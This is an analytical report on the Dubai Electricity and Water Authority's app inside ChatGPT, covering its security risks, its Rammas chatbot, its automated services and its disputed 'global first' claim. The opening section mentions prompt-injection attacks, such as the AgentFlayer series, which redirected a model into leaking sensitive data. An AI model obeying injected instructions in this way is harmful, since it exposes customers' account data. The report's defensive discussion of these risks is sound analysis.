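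OpenAI reports that the training has measurably increased resistance to prompt injection, but the whitepaper gives no success rate. The whitepaper mentions one publicised series of attacks, AgentFlayer, whose prompts could redirect a model to leak sensitive data, and says that OpenAI's monitoring and other tools can mitigate such prompts. OpenAI is more cautious in its advice to publishers, telling them to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers and to check every input, even those from the model.

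An attacker who takes over a conversation can do only what the connected app allows, so DEWA can limit the damage through the design of its tools. If the app can only look up a balance, a stranger could learn only the balance. The same attack is much more serious if the app can also change a phone number or return two years of daily consumption. Customers also have some control, but those who let ChatGPT read their data without asking first give up one of the safeguards for convenience.

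### Imitation apps and fraud in DEWA's name

A criminal could try to publish an app that looks like DEWA's and use it to collect account numbers. OpenAI's review and identity checks, described earlier, make this difficult in the official directory. If a malicious app gets through, OpenAI can disable it immediately, remove it from the directory and block further use. OpenAI's listed responses also include notifying affected business administrators, but not individual users.

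The directory's checks do not cover custom apps that organisations add to ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not vet or certify these apps. OpenAI warns that they could try to steal information or use misleading panels to encourage unsafe actions. It screens them for known malicious domains and requires each panel to identify its developer, but it advises organisations to connect only to services they know and trust. An employee who sees a "DEWA" app on a work account should therefore check that it is the official one from the directory.

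Fraudsters can text customers a threat to cut off their supply unless they pay through a link. This takes much less work than building an app, and it can reach people who have never used ChatGPT. A customer who receives such a message could ask DEWA's official app for their balance instead of following the link, and a balance of zero would show that the demand is false. This works only if ChatGPT calls DEWA's app. If it searches the web instead, it might find a convincing imitation of DEWA's website.

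The app could also make some frauds more believable. Customers who get used to paying bills from a link in a chat may be less suspicious of links in other chats. DEWA could reduce this risk by always sending customers to the same address on its own website and publicising that address. OpenAI also bans apps from collecting card numbers, passwords and one-time codes, so customers can tell that any app asking for these inside ChatGPT is breaking the rules, whatever name it uses.

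DEWA advises customers who think someone has compromised their privacy to close all browsers, change their password immediately and contact customer care by phone or email. These instructions are for the website. Changing the password may not cancel an access token DEWA has already issued, so anyone who has linked an account to ChatGPT should also disconnect the app and ask DEWA to confirm that the old connection no longer works.

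## DEWA's other AI services and the demand for this one

DEWA had run its own chatbot, Rammas, for about nine years before it launched its ChatGPT app. Customers could already check a balance through WhatsApp and pay a bill through Rammas, the website or the smartphone app, so the new app mostly gave them another place to do the same things.

### Rammas from 2017 to 2026

DEWA launched Rammas, which it calls its "virtual employee", in the first quarter of 2017. By 2023, Rammas was available around the clock in Arabic and English on DEWA's website and smartphone app, Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Amazon's Alexa and Google's voice assistant, according to Dubai Media Office's *DEWA's digital transformation accelerates Dubai's smart city vision*. DEWA was therefore reaching customers through other companies' platforms before it used ChatGPT.

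On 8 February 2023, three years to the day before it announced the ChatGPT app, DEWA said it would add "ChatGPT technology" to its services with support from Microsoft. Rammas already used Microsoft's AI, according to DEWA (2023). DEWA planned to provide the technology through Moro Hub, a data centre company owned by its digital arm, according to Dubai Media Office's *DEWA to enrich its services with ChatGPT technology*. Al-Monitor (2023) noted that DEWA gave no specifics beyond saying the technology would support customers and employees. "ChatGPT technology" loosely meant the kind of language model behind ChatGPT, which DEWA later built into its own assistant.

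The pilot began on DEWA's website in April 2023. By the end of that month, Rammas had answered more than seven million enquiries since its launch, according to Dubai Media Office's *DEWA initiates pilot use of ChatGPT to enhance the capabilities of Rammas*. Over the next two months, the new version answered 32,084 queries on the website and smartphone app, or about 16,000 a month. Dubai Media Office's *DEWA’s virtual employee achieves remarkable results during pilot use of ChatGPT* put customer happiness with the new version at 90%. Rammas had averaged more than 90,000 queries a month since 2017, but the pilot probably reached only some of its users, so the lower number does not show that customers disliked the new version.

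Satisfaction with Rammas reached 95% in the first half of 2024, according to Dubai Media Office's *Rammas, DEWA’s virtual employee supported by ChatGPT, enhances its leadership*. DEWA did not publish the number of ratings behind this figure. It also did not publish a comparable score from before the ChatGPT pilot, so the figure can't show whether the new model made customers happier. Customers can rate individual replies, and if the score comes from those ratings, it leaves out everyone who didn't submit one. A satisfied customer may also have received a wrong answer without noticing.

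Rammas's total passed 9.6 million enquiries by the end of June 2024 and 13 million by the end of May 2026. That is roughly 150,000 a month between those dates, or a little more than one enquiry a year for each DEWA account. The totals are too heavily rounded to show whether monthly enquiries have risen or fallen since the pilot. In August 2026, Al Bayan summarised an article in which Al Tayer said Rammas had handled all 13 million without human intervention. Some of those customers may have phoned DEWA afterwards because the reply did not help.

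In July 2026, DEWA said Rammas uses GPT-4o and takes its answers directly from DEWA's website. It can also give customers a link to the service they need.

### How the ChatGPT app differs from Rammas

Rammas and the ChatGPT app both use OpenAI models, but DEWA runs Rammas itself and the app works inside ChatGPT. DEWA has not published Rammas's technical design, so parts of the middle column below are inferences from how organisations usually build such assistants.

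| | Rammas on DEWA's website | DEWA's app in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the interface | DEWA | OpenAI |
| Who decides which models are available | DEWA | OpenAI |
| Who sets the assistant's general rules | DEWA, within its suppliers' terms | OpenAI |
| Who keeps the full conversation | DEWA or its contractors | OpenAI |
| What DEWA can see | The customer's questions and the replies | The requests ChatGPT sends to its server |
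| What customers can discuss | Mainly DEWA's services | Almost anything |

If hundreds of customers ask Rammas about a new charge that DEWA's website does not explain, DEWA can find the questions in its records and add an explanation. But if they ask ChatGPT and the model answers without calling the app, DEWA's server receives nothing, and DEWA may never learn that anyone was confused.

DEWA also has more control over Rammas's behaviour than over ChatGPT's. It can tell Rammas never to guess the reason for a high bill, or to give the customer care number whenever someone reports a power cut. In ChatGPT, DEWA controls only its tools, their instructions and the data they return.

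In exchange, customers get a more capable assistant. ChatGPT's newer models do much better than GPT-4o on the customer service tests described earlier. ChatGPT also converses in many languages, while Rammas offered only two in 2023, so the app could be more useful to customers who prefer Hindi or Urdu. Customers can also ask for a balance and plan the month's household budget in the same conversation.

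DEWA's own channels are probably still better than ChatGPT for managing consumption. Its "Smart Living" programme has dashboards for tracking electricity and water use, and it alerts customers when their water use is unusually high, which may indicate a leak. DEWA has not announced either feature for ChatGPT.

### What DEWA's agentic services do

Much of the work done by DEWA's AI agents is invisible to customers. In the July rollout, agents generated parts of web pages and app screens, checked them against DEWA's design standards, and wrote and ran software tests. DEWA credited them with improvements of about 80% in design work and 85% in the efficiency of checking tests. Customers may notice fewer faults on the website as a result.

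DEWA then converted 16 of its 21 customer services to self-executing AI in less than 90 days, finishing by the end of September, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«ديوا» تحول 16 خدمة إلى الذكاء الاصطناعي ذاتي التنفيذ* (2026). The newspaper reported that applying for an electricity and water connection now took two minutes and settling payments took 12 minutes. The two minutes cover only the application, so a customer may wait longer for the supply.

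DEWA announced the last five conversions on 3 December, and Al Bayan described what the software does in each. Two of the services issue no-objection certificates, in which DEWA confirms it does not object to planned construction near its cables or pipes.

| Service | What the software does | Result DEWA reported |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds of amounts due | Checks attached documents and matches proof of payment with DEWA's records | 63% fewer incomplete requests |
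| Checks of electricity and water consumption | Analyses usage, investigates unusual cases and helps identify likely causes and a suitable response | None |
| No-objection certificates for infrastructure | Completes the approval of plans in a single step | 95% less time and more than 4,700 staff hours saved a year |
| No-objection certificates for building (water) | Checks that documents are complete and sends comments to an employee | Up to 67% less time reviewing documents |
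| Demolition permits | Reviews documents and points out omissions | None |

The percentages have no baselines. A 63% reduction in incomplete refund requests would prevent 630 a month if DEWA used to receive 1,000, but only about six if it used to receive ten. It is also unclear how the software achieves the reduction. It may warn customers about a missing document before they submit a request, or it may find the payment in DEWA's records so that customers no longer have to prove it.

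The saving of 4,700 hours must be a projection, because DEWA had not yet converted the infrastructure service at the end of September. It is roughly the number of hours two or three full-time employees work in a year. If the 95% reduction refers to the same staff hours, plan approval previously took about 4,950 hours a year and now takes about 250. But this calculation would not apply if the 95% measures how long an applicant waits, which could include time when nobody is working on the file.

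DEWA gave a more informative figure earlier, in June, when it reported that it had cut the time for refunding a security deposit from four days to eight minutes, with no human intervention. According to Al Bayan's August report, this applies to refunds of up to AED 4,000. DEWA did not specify whether eight minutes was an average, or whether it was measured to the approval of the refund or to the customer's receipt of the money.

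DEWA's Arabic term for these services translates roughly as "self-executing and self-leading", but people still do part of the work. For building certificates, the software sends its comments to an employee, who completes the procedure. This is sensible, because a mistaken certificate could lead a contractor to dig into a water main. The claim that DEWA has converted 100% of its services therefore means that they all use an AI agent somewhere, though some still need staff.

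### The UAE's 50% target

DEWA compares its results with a UAE government target to convert 50% of government sectors and services to agentic AI within two years. By September, DEWA had converted 16 of its 21 services, already more than half. Its announcement presents converting 100% of them as far above the target.

The comparison favors DEWA, because the target covers government sectors and services across the country, while DEWA's percentage covers only its own list. Counting services also gives a demolition permit the same weight as a service that customers use every month. The published reports don't define when a service counts as converted, and they mention no outside check. The 50% target is fairly easy if a single automated document check is enough, but DEWA's building certificates might not qualify if the government requires software to make decisions by itself.

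### Whether ChatGPT users can reach the agentic services

No published evidence shows that a customer can start any of the newly automated procedures from ChatGPT. A customer could ask ChatGPT which documents a refund requires, but that is different from submitting the request. The closest overlap is in billing, where the app's listing mentions payment and DEWA reports faster payment settlement. Nothing published connects the two, and a faster process inside DEWA would help customers however they paid.

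DEWA could later connect the ChatGPT app to its other AI services. To request a refund for a customer, the app would need a secure sign-in, permission to create a request in DEWA's system and a tool that accepts the customer's documents. The refund software could then check that request like any other. In February, DEWA spoke of giving customers access through "multi-agent systems", and in December Al Tayer described a system of AI agents that coordinate with one another, but he did not say that ChatGPT was part of it.

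### Whether AI is becoming "a primary channel"

Al Tayer gave no figures to support his claim that AI platforms are becoming "a primary channel" for dealing with government, but there is strong evidence that people in the UAE use AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) reports that 64.0% of the UAE's working-age population used AI at the end of 2025, the highest share of any country and up from 59.4% earlier that year.

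This estimate covers AI tools in general, not only ChatGPT. According to tbreak's *UAE beats the world on AI adoption*, Microsoft infers usage mainly from Windows computer data, which it then adjusts, so its estimates can be wrong for countries where people mostly use phones. tbreak recommends treating the rankings as a rough guide.

Gulf News' *ChatGPT creator OpenAI has announced a new feature for UAE business users* reported OpenAI figures showing that about 60% of people aged 18 to 24 and half of those aged 25 to 34 used ChatGPT every week, and that the number of users in the UAE had tripled in a year. In August 2026, Ata's *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption* reported that the World Bank had also ranked the country highly.

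These figures show that many people in Dubai could try DEWA's app without learning to use a new chatbot. However, the age groups OpenAI highlighted may not match the people who pay DEWA's bills. A student living with parents or a young worker renting a room in a shared flat may use ChatGPT every day but have no DEWA account.

General ChatGPT use is also a poor guide to how people deal with a utility. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers conversation topics, users' ages and country rankings, but has no figures on app use or enquiries to public services. In *From asking to doing*, OpenAI reported in August that people worldwide were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task at work as outside it. Outside work, seeking information remained the largest category. A question about a bill fits that pattern better than a refund request does, but the pattern doesn't show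 that people want to use ChatGPT for either.

DEWA's figures show no sign of a shift to AI platforms. Dubai Media Office reported that customers completed more than 14 million digital transactions through the website and smartphone app in 2024. DEWA (2025) counted more than 7.2 million in the first half of 2025. The total rose about 3% to 7.4 million in the first half of 2026, when the ChatGPT app was available for almost five months. DEWA has not said whether that total includes requests made through ChatGPT.

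Dubai Media Office put the digital adoption rate at 99.5% for 2025, and it was the same at the end of June 2026. The ChatGPT app could hardly have raised it, because so few transactions were left to move online. Customers might still have switched to ChatGPT from other digital channels, such as the website, since that wouldn't change the rate.

Rammas is a better guide to how much customers use AI to deal with DEWA. In more than nine years it handled about 13 million enquiries, fewer than the digital transactions customers completed in 2024 alone. Enquiries differ from transactions, and DEWA may count some contacts as both. Even so, Rammas has not become the main way to use DEWA's services, although it is free and on DEWA's own website. The ChatGPT app takes extra steps to find and connect.

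No published evidence supports "a primary channel" as a description of how customers dealt with DEWA in 2026. Al Tayer may still prove right about the future, and Dubai is a more likely place than most for such a change.

### How many customers use the app

DEWA has published no usage figures for the ChatGPT app, and the number of people who could use it doesn't show how many do. Suppose half of DEWA's roughly 1.365 million accounts belong to people who use ChatGPT every week. If 1% of that half were connected to the app, there would be about 6,800 connected accounts, and if 20% were, about 136,500. All the figures on AI use in the UAE are consistent with either result.

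About two months into the Rammas pilot in 2023, DEWA reported the number of queries and a satisfaction score. It has released neither for the ChatGPT app, which it launched ten months ago. In June, DEWA listed the app among its achievements and gave a total for Rammas, but not for the app. Low use would explain the difference, but DEWA may have decided not to publish figures for a service it is still expanding.

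DEWA could collect basic usage numbers without relying on OpenAI, because its own server receives every request that ChatGPT sends to the app. It could count balance enquiries, failed requests and charger searches. If customers have to sign in, it could also count how many return the next month. Repeat visits would be better evidence that customers found the app useful, since a large number of first-time connections might only reflect curiosity after the launch.

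It would also help to know whether customers who check a balance in ChatGPT then open DEWA's website to confirm it, because in that case the app has added a step. DEWA could test for this by comparing app users' visits to its other channels before and after they connected.

### Customers who do not use ChatGPT

Microsoft's estimate implies that about 36% of working-age people in the UAE did not use AI at the end of 2025. It leaves out people above working age, who may be less likely to use a chatbot and more likely to need help. Some ChatGPT users do not want it to handle their household bills.

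These customers can still use DEWA's website and smartphone app, or speak to someone instead. In 2023 DEWA had a customer care centre with an automated phone system, a text and video chat service called Hayak, and a round-the-clock service called Ash'ir for customers with hearing or speech impairments. Staff spoke Arabic, English, Hindi, French and Urdu, among other languages. DEWA reported that it answered calls in 2022 in an average of 15 seconds.

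DEWA also listed five Customer Happiness Centres in 2023, one of them at its head office. It has since opened a new headquarters, so the list may have changed. By 2023, DEWA had turned the centres into self-service sites where customers could get help from an employee by video call. Someone who visits a centre because they find screens difficult may still have to use a screen there.

The 99.5% digital adoption rate can include transactions made for people who can't use the digital services themselves. If a daughter pays her father's bill on the website, for example, DEWA counts a digital transaction. If the rate is the digital share of all transactions, the other 0.5% amounted to about 37,000 non-digital transactions in the first half of 2026.

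When DEWA began the Rammas pilot in 2023, Al Tayer said one purpose of its AI work was to reduce visits to the Customer Happiness Centres. Fewer visits could shorten the wait for people who still need to go, or give DEWA a reason to close a centre. DEWA has not linked the ChatGPT app to any closure.

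## Was it a global first?

In its announcement of 8 February 2026, DEWA called itself the "first government entity and first utility worldwide" to provide services "through AI platforms". The title above that statement is about ChatGPT's Apps Directory, so readers could easily assume that the claim is about the directory too. As worded, it covers far more. Reports of the launch run together three claims, which different evidence would disprove:

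- DEWA was the first government body in ChatGPT's directory. An older listing by any other public body would disprove this.
- DEWA was the first utility in ChatGPT's directory. An older listing by any company that supplies electricity, gas or water would disprove this.
- DEWA was the first government body, and the first utility, to provide services through any AI platform. An earlier service on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, might be enough to disprove this, depending on what counts as an AI platform.

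Some news outlets narrowed the claim. Menon reported it in full in the Gulf News article and attributed it to DEWA, but the headline mentions only a "global first for government utilities". Dubai Eye 103.8 also wrote "government utility". This wording merges DEWA's two titles into one that is much easier to defend. An earlier launch by a ministry or a private electricity company would not disprove it, because neither is a government utility.

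Middle East AI News kept both titles but limited them to the ChatGPT Apps Directory. *UAE companies bring AI into everyday services as digital habits shift* (Ibrahim, 2026) repeated that version as fact in April, without attributing it to DEWA. None of these reports mentions a check with OpenAI or a comparison with other apps.

### Listings in ChatGPT's directory before 8 February

DEWA's announcement came 53 days after OpenAI began accepting app submissions on 17 December 2025. OpenAI planned to release the first approved apps only in the new year, so a rival had less than six weeks to launch first.

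No other public body, energy supplier or water company is known to have published an app in that time. OpenAI named none in its December announcement. The company has the publication dates that could settle whether DEWA was first, but it does not appear to have confirmed DEWA's claim.

Third-party catalogues are little help because they can miss an app's early history. App Tracker first recorded DEWA's app about ten weeks after the launch, so another app first recorded in April or May could have been live in January. For example, the site first recorded *Texas Electricity Plans* on 13 May, but the app was already at version 4.0.0, which suggests earlier releases. Its publisher, Meter Energy, only compares electricity retailers' plans and does not enrol customers or supply power, so the app's date doesn't affect whether DEWA was first. However, a utility's app could have the same gap in its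 record.

The date of DEWA's own listing is also uncertain, because the announcement gives the day DEWA publicised the app and the listing may have gone live earlier. A rival's listing would disprove either directory claim only if it was older than DEWA's actual listing.

The claim to be the first utility is probably true, and is the safer of the two. There are far fewer utilities than public bodies, and a utility that had offered services in ChatGPT earlier would have had good reason to advertise it.

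"Government entity" is a much bigger category. DEWA is a listed company with a government majority shareholder, so it qualifies only under a broad definition, which would also include state-owned airlines, railways and banks, as well as city councils and public universities. Any of them could have published a small app in January without a press release. The claim to be the first government body in the directory is plausible, but nobody has shown it to be true.

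### Earlier services outside the directory

The claim about AI platforms has no starting date, so older services count too. These are the main candidates:

| Date | Service | Who ran it | What it offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Just Energy on Alexa | An energy retailer | Personal bill details |
| 2016 | EDF Energy on Alexa | An energy supplier | Personal balance and meter readings |
| April 2017 | Rammas on Alexa, in English | DEWA | Answers to customers' enquiries |
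| December 2021 | DEWA on Alexa, in Arabic | DEWA | Personal bills and consumption |
| 15 January 2026 | Public services in the Qwen app | Alibaba | Guidance and links to official channels |
| 22 January 2026 | GovInfo MCP server | US Government Publishing Office | Public documents |
| By 30 January 2026 | Diia.AI | Government of Ukraine | Personal income certificates |
| 6 February 2026 | eSankhyiki MCP server | India's National Statistics Office | Public statistics |

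Outside companies can add functions, called skills, to the voice assistant Alexa, much as they can add apps to ChatGPT. Just Energy said in *Customers Gain Access to Account Details and other services through Voice Command* (2016) that its Texas customers could hear their bill details, switch between accounts and ask for energy advice through Alexa. Like DEWA, it claimed a first, calling itself the first energy retailer to use Alexa.

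EDF Energy, a British supplier, built its Alexa skill in five two-week stages, according to Amazon's *EDF Energy and Alexa Give Customers More Control over Their Energy Accounts* (2016). The team started with the secure link between Alexa and EDF Energy's systems, then added balance enquiries and then meter readings. The skill closely resembles DEWA's app in that a customer asks another company's assistant a question, and the balance comes from the supplier's records. The French state owned most of EDF Energy's parent company, so EDF Energy is arguably a government entity by the standard that makes DEWA one.

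Hydro Ottawa later became the first Canadian utility with a voice assistant skill, according to Capital Magazine's *Hydro Ottawa A Voice for Progress* (2018). Its customer service team took up the idea after seeing how many people had bought smart speakers over the holidays.

DEWA was also early on Alexa. DEWA (2017) announced that it was the first government entity to add its virtual employee, Rammas, to Alexa. DEWA's *Amazon Alexa* page has since narrowed this to the first government entity in the UAE "to add Rammas in English", which no other entity could have done because Rammas belongs to DEWA.

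In December 2021 DEWA added Arabic to its Alexa service and called itself the world's first government utility to offer Arabic services on Alexa (DEWA, 2021). Customers could check their monthly bill, past statements, electricity and water consumption, and carbon footprint. In its 2026 announcement, DEWA did not promise past statements or consumption data in ChatGPT, so on paper the older Alexa service offered more.

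If Alexa is an AI platform, DEWA did not "become" the first to use one in 2026, because it had been on Alexa since 2017. DEWA's own earlier services can't show that someone else was first, but Just Energy and EDF Energy were on Alexa before DEWA.

A public body can run an MCP server without publishing an app in ChatGPT's directory, and users then add the server's address to their own assistant. The US Government Publishing Office opened a preview of such a server for GovInfo, its collection of federal documents. GovInfo's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* describes it as the office's first officially supported way for language models and AI agents to use the collection. GovInfo dates the preview to 22 January, 17 days before DEWA's announcement.

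India's National Statistics Office launched a test version of its own server on 6 February, two days before DEWA. According to Business Today (2026), it covered seven sets of statistics, including consumer prices and the labour force survey. The ministry's page, MoSPI's *eSankhyiki MCP Server*, tells users to enter the address in Claude, ChatGPT or another compatible program.

The US Census Bureau has also released a server, according to FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data*. In a pilot that FedScoop also reported on, ChatGPT and Gemini initially got none of the questions about federal spending right and 2.1% of those about a set of public health data. With MCP servers, accuracy rose to 95% across both sets. An official server can therefore make a chatbot much more accurate, even when the underlying data is already public.

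None of these servers gives access to a customer's account. They also suit researchers and developers better than the general public, because each user has to set up the connection.

In China, public services appeared inside a general-purpose assistant 24 days before DEWA's launch. On 15 January, Alibaba upgraded its chatbot, Qwen, to help with passport renewals, household registration and social benefits through its payment app, Alipay (Alibaba, 2026). eHangzhou's *World's first 'comprehensive AI shopper' debuts in Hangzhou* (2026) reports that the public test included more than 50 government services. Qwen had over 100 million monthly users.

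The number makes the service sound more extensive than Alibaba describes. With the user's authorisation, Qwen gives structured guidance and links to official channels, where the user presumably completes the procedure. Alibaba ran the launch, and its announcement doesn't show that any ministry chose to offer services through Qwen. The launch is therefore a strong precedent for government services in a chatbot, but a weaker one for a government body providing them there.

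Ukraine's Diia.AI goes further than Qwen or DEWA's app. A citizen who writes "I need an income certificate" receives the document in their account on Diia, the state's online portal. The OECD's entry on the project, *Diia.AI* (2026), dates from 30 January, so the service is at least nine days older than DEWA's. GovInsider's *Ukraine launches world's first government AI agent* describes Ukraine as the first government to deliver services through an AI agent in a chat. Diia.AI uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model but runs on the government's portal, not inside a Google product.

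OpenAI introduced an earlier kind of ChatGPT plugin in 2023 and custom GPTs later that year. Both could fetch data from outside services, so a utility or a city could have used one to answer customers' questions years before DEWA. No such case has been confirmed, but an obscure one would be easy to miss because OpenAI shut down the 2023 plugins in 2024 and people have made millions of custom GPTs.

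### What DEWA meant by "AI platforms"

DEWA could reply that "AI platforms" means general assistants built on large language models, which would exclude the old voice assistants. Its announcement supports this reading by referring to "global platforms powered by advanced large language models, including ChatGPT". The two kinds of assistant also work differently. EDF Energy had to define each kind of request in advance, such as balance checks and meter readings, while ChatGPT can take a loosely worded question about a bill in the middle of a conversation about air conditioning.

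DEWA's past use of the term "AI platform" counts against the reply. The web address of DEWA's *AI-Powered Customer Service* (2018) describes DEWA as first on Google's AI platform, apparently meaning Google's voice assistant. If a voice assistant counted as an AI platform in 2018, DEWA needs to explain why Alexa did not. Still, terms change, and it's fair to judge the 2026 announcement mainly by its own text.

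DEWA's claim to be the first utility holds under the narrower meaning, which excludes Just Energy, EDF Energy and Hydro Ottawa. No other utility is known to have offered its services in a general assistant of this kind before February 2026.

DEWA's claim to be the first government entity does not hold. Two public bodies, the US Government Publishing Office and India's National Statistics Office, had opened servers for use with assistants based on large language models before 8 February. DEWA could not easily object that public information is not a service, because its own list of services in ChatGPT includes charger locations and office working hours, and because publishing statistics is the service a statistics office provides.

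A better objection is that the American and Indian servers were test versions that users had to connect themselves, while DEWA offered a finished app to ordinary customers. That difference matters, but DEWA didn't mention accounts, ease of use or who the users are in its claim.

DEWA's claim about AI platforms, as worded, is false for government entities. For utilities, it is false if Alexa counts as an AI platform and probably true if only assistants like ChatGPT do. A narrower claim would fit all the known evidence, namely that DEWA was the first government body or utility to offer customers their own account information inside a general-purpose AI assistant. Even this assumes that the account functions worked on launch day, as the announcement implied.

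### The 2023 claim about ChatGPT technology

DEWA had already claimed a global first involving ChatGPT in February 2023, when it announced plans to use the technology in its services. The subheading of Dubai Media Office's version of the announcement describes DEWA as "the first utility in the world" to do so, but the body text says DEWA would become the first utility in the world and the first government body in the UAE to do so once the work was done. The 2026 claim extended the comparison to government bodies worldwide.

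On the day of that announcement, DEWA described only work in progress. Its pilot in Rammas began in April, according to Dubai Media Office. Al-Monitor wrote that DEWA was "claiming" to be first, but the UAE Government's *ChatGPT* page describes DEWA as the first utility globally to use ChatGPT, although two sentences earlier it says DEWA is still "working to engage ChatGPT".

To disprove the claim, someone would have to find a utility that used the technology between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and DEWA's pilot. But DEWA never defined "use". If an employee asking ChatGPT to draft a letter counts, some other utility almost certainly did so before DEWA, and no one would have kept a record. If only a service for customers counts, DEWA had a good chance of being first, because it acted within months of the release.

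The UAE part of the claim is just as hard to check. The same government page lists a tool from the telecoms regulator that uses ChatGPT to suggest web domain names, and an assistant for questions about government services, but gives no dates for either. DEWA's claim was premature in February 2023 and remains unproven.

DEWA's 2023 use of OpenAI's technology gives little support to the claim that DEWA achieved a global first in 2026 by offering its services inside ChatGPT, because the 2023 project added that technology to DEWA's own assistant.

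### Launches since February 2026

No other government or utility is known to have launched an app inside ChatGPT in the ten months since DEWA's announcement. Public bodies have evidently been slow to launch such apps, so it is a little less likely that one did so before DEWA without being noticed.

Most of the energy apps so far come from comparison companies. Japan's ENECHANGE released one on 25 May that suggests electricity and gas plans based on a user's home and household size, according to Washinmura's *ENECHANGE Launches ChatGPT App to Offer Personalized Electricity and Gas Plan Proposals* (2026), which calls it an industry first. The British comparison site MoneySuperMarket added energy deals to its existing ChatGPT app, according to FinTech Global's *MoneySuperMarket adds energy comparison to ChatGPT app*. Meter Energy has a similar app in Texas.

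These comparison apps can work from a postcode or a few details about the household, so they don't need a supplier's billing records. They also depend on customers being free to change supplier, so they would be no use in Dubai, where DEWA is the only one.

The clearest follower within the UAE is Yango, a private transport company. Ibrahim reported that in April it brought its ride-hailing service into ChatGPT in more than 25 countries. Users can compare routes and see fares and arrival times in the chat, but they book in Yango's app or on its website.

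Governments have meanwhile put their chat services on platforms of their own:

- The United Kingdom launched GOV.UK Chat in the GOV.UK app on 14 May, as announced in the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). In the pilots described earlier, it had no access to users' personal records.
- Ukraine extended Diia.AI from the web to its mobile app, where it can also handle traffic fines and residency certificates, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile*.
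- Kazakhstan made 50 services available through a state assistant called eGov GPT and plans at least 150 more, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Makes 50 Government Services Available Through eGov GPT*. An official compared the experience to using ChatGPT, but citizens use the government's system.

After DEWA's launch, Middle East AI News suggested that other governments might use it as a template. So far they have adopted conversational services but run them on their own platforms rather than inside ChatGPT, which lets them keep the kind of control that DEWA has over Rammas. Ukraine's designers went further and kept state registry data separate from the cloud systems that Diia.AI also uses. In contrast, a DEWA customer's balance has to reach OpenAI before ChatGPT can report it.
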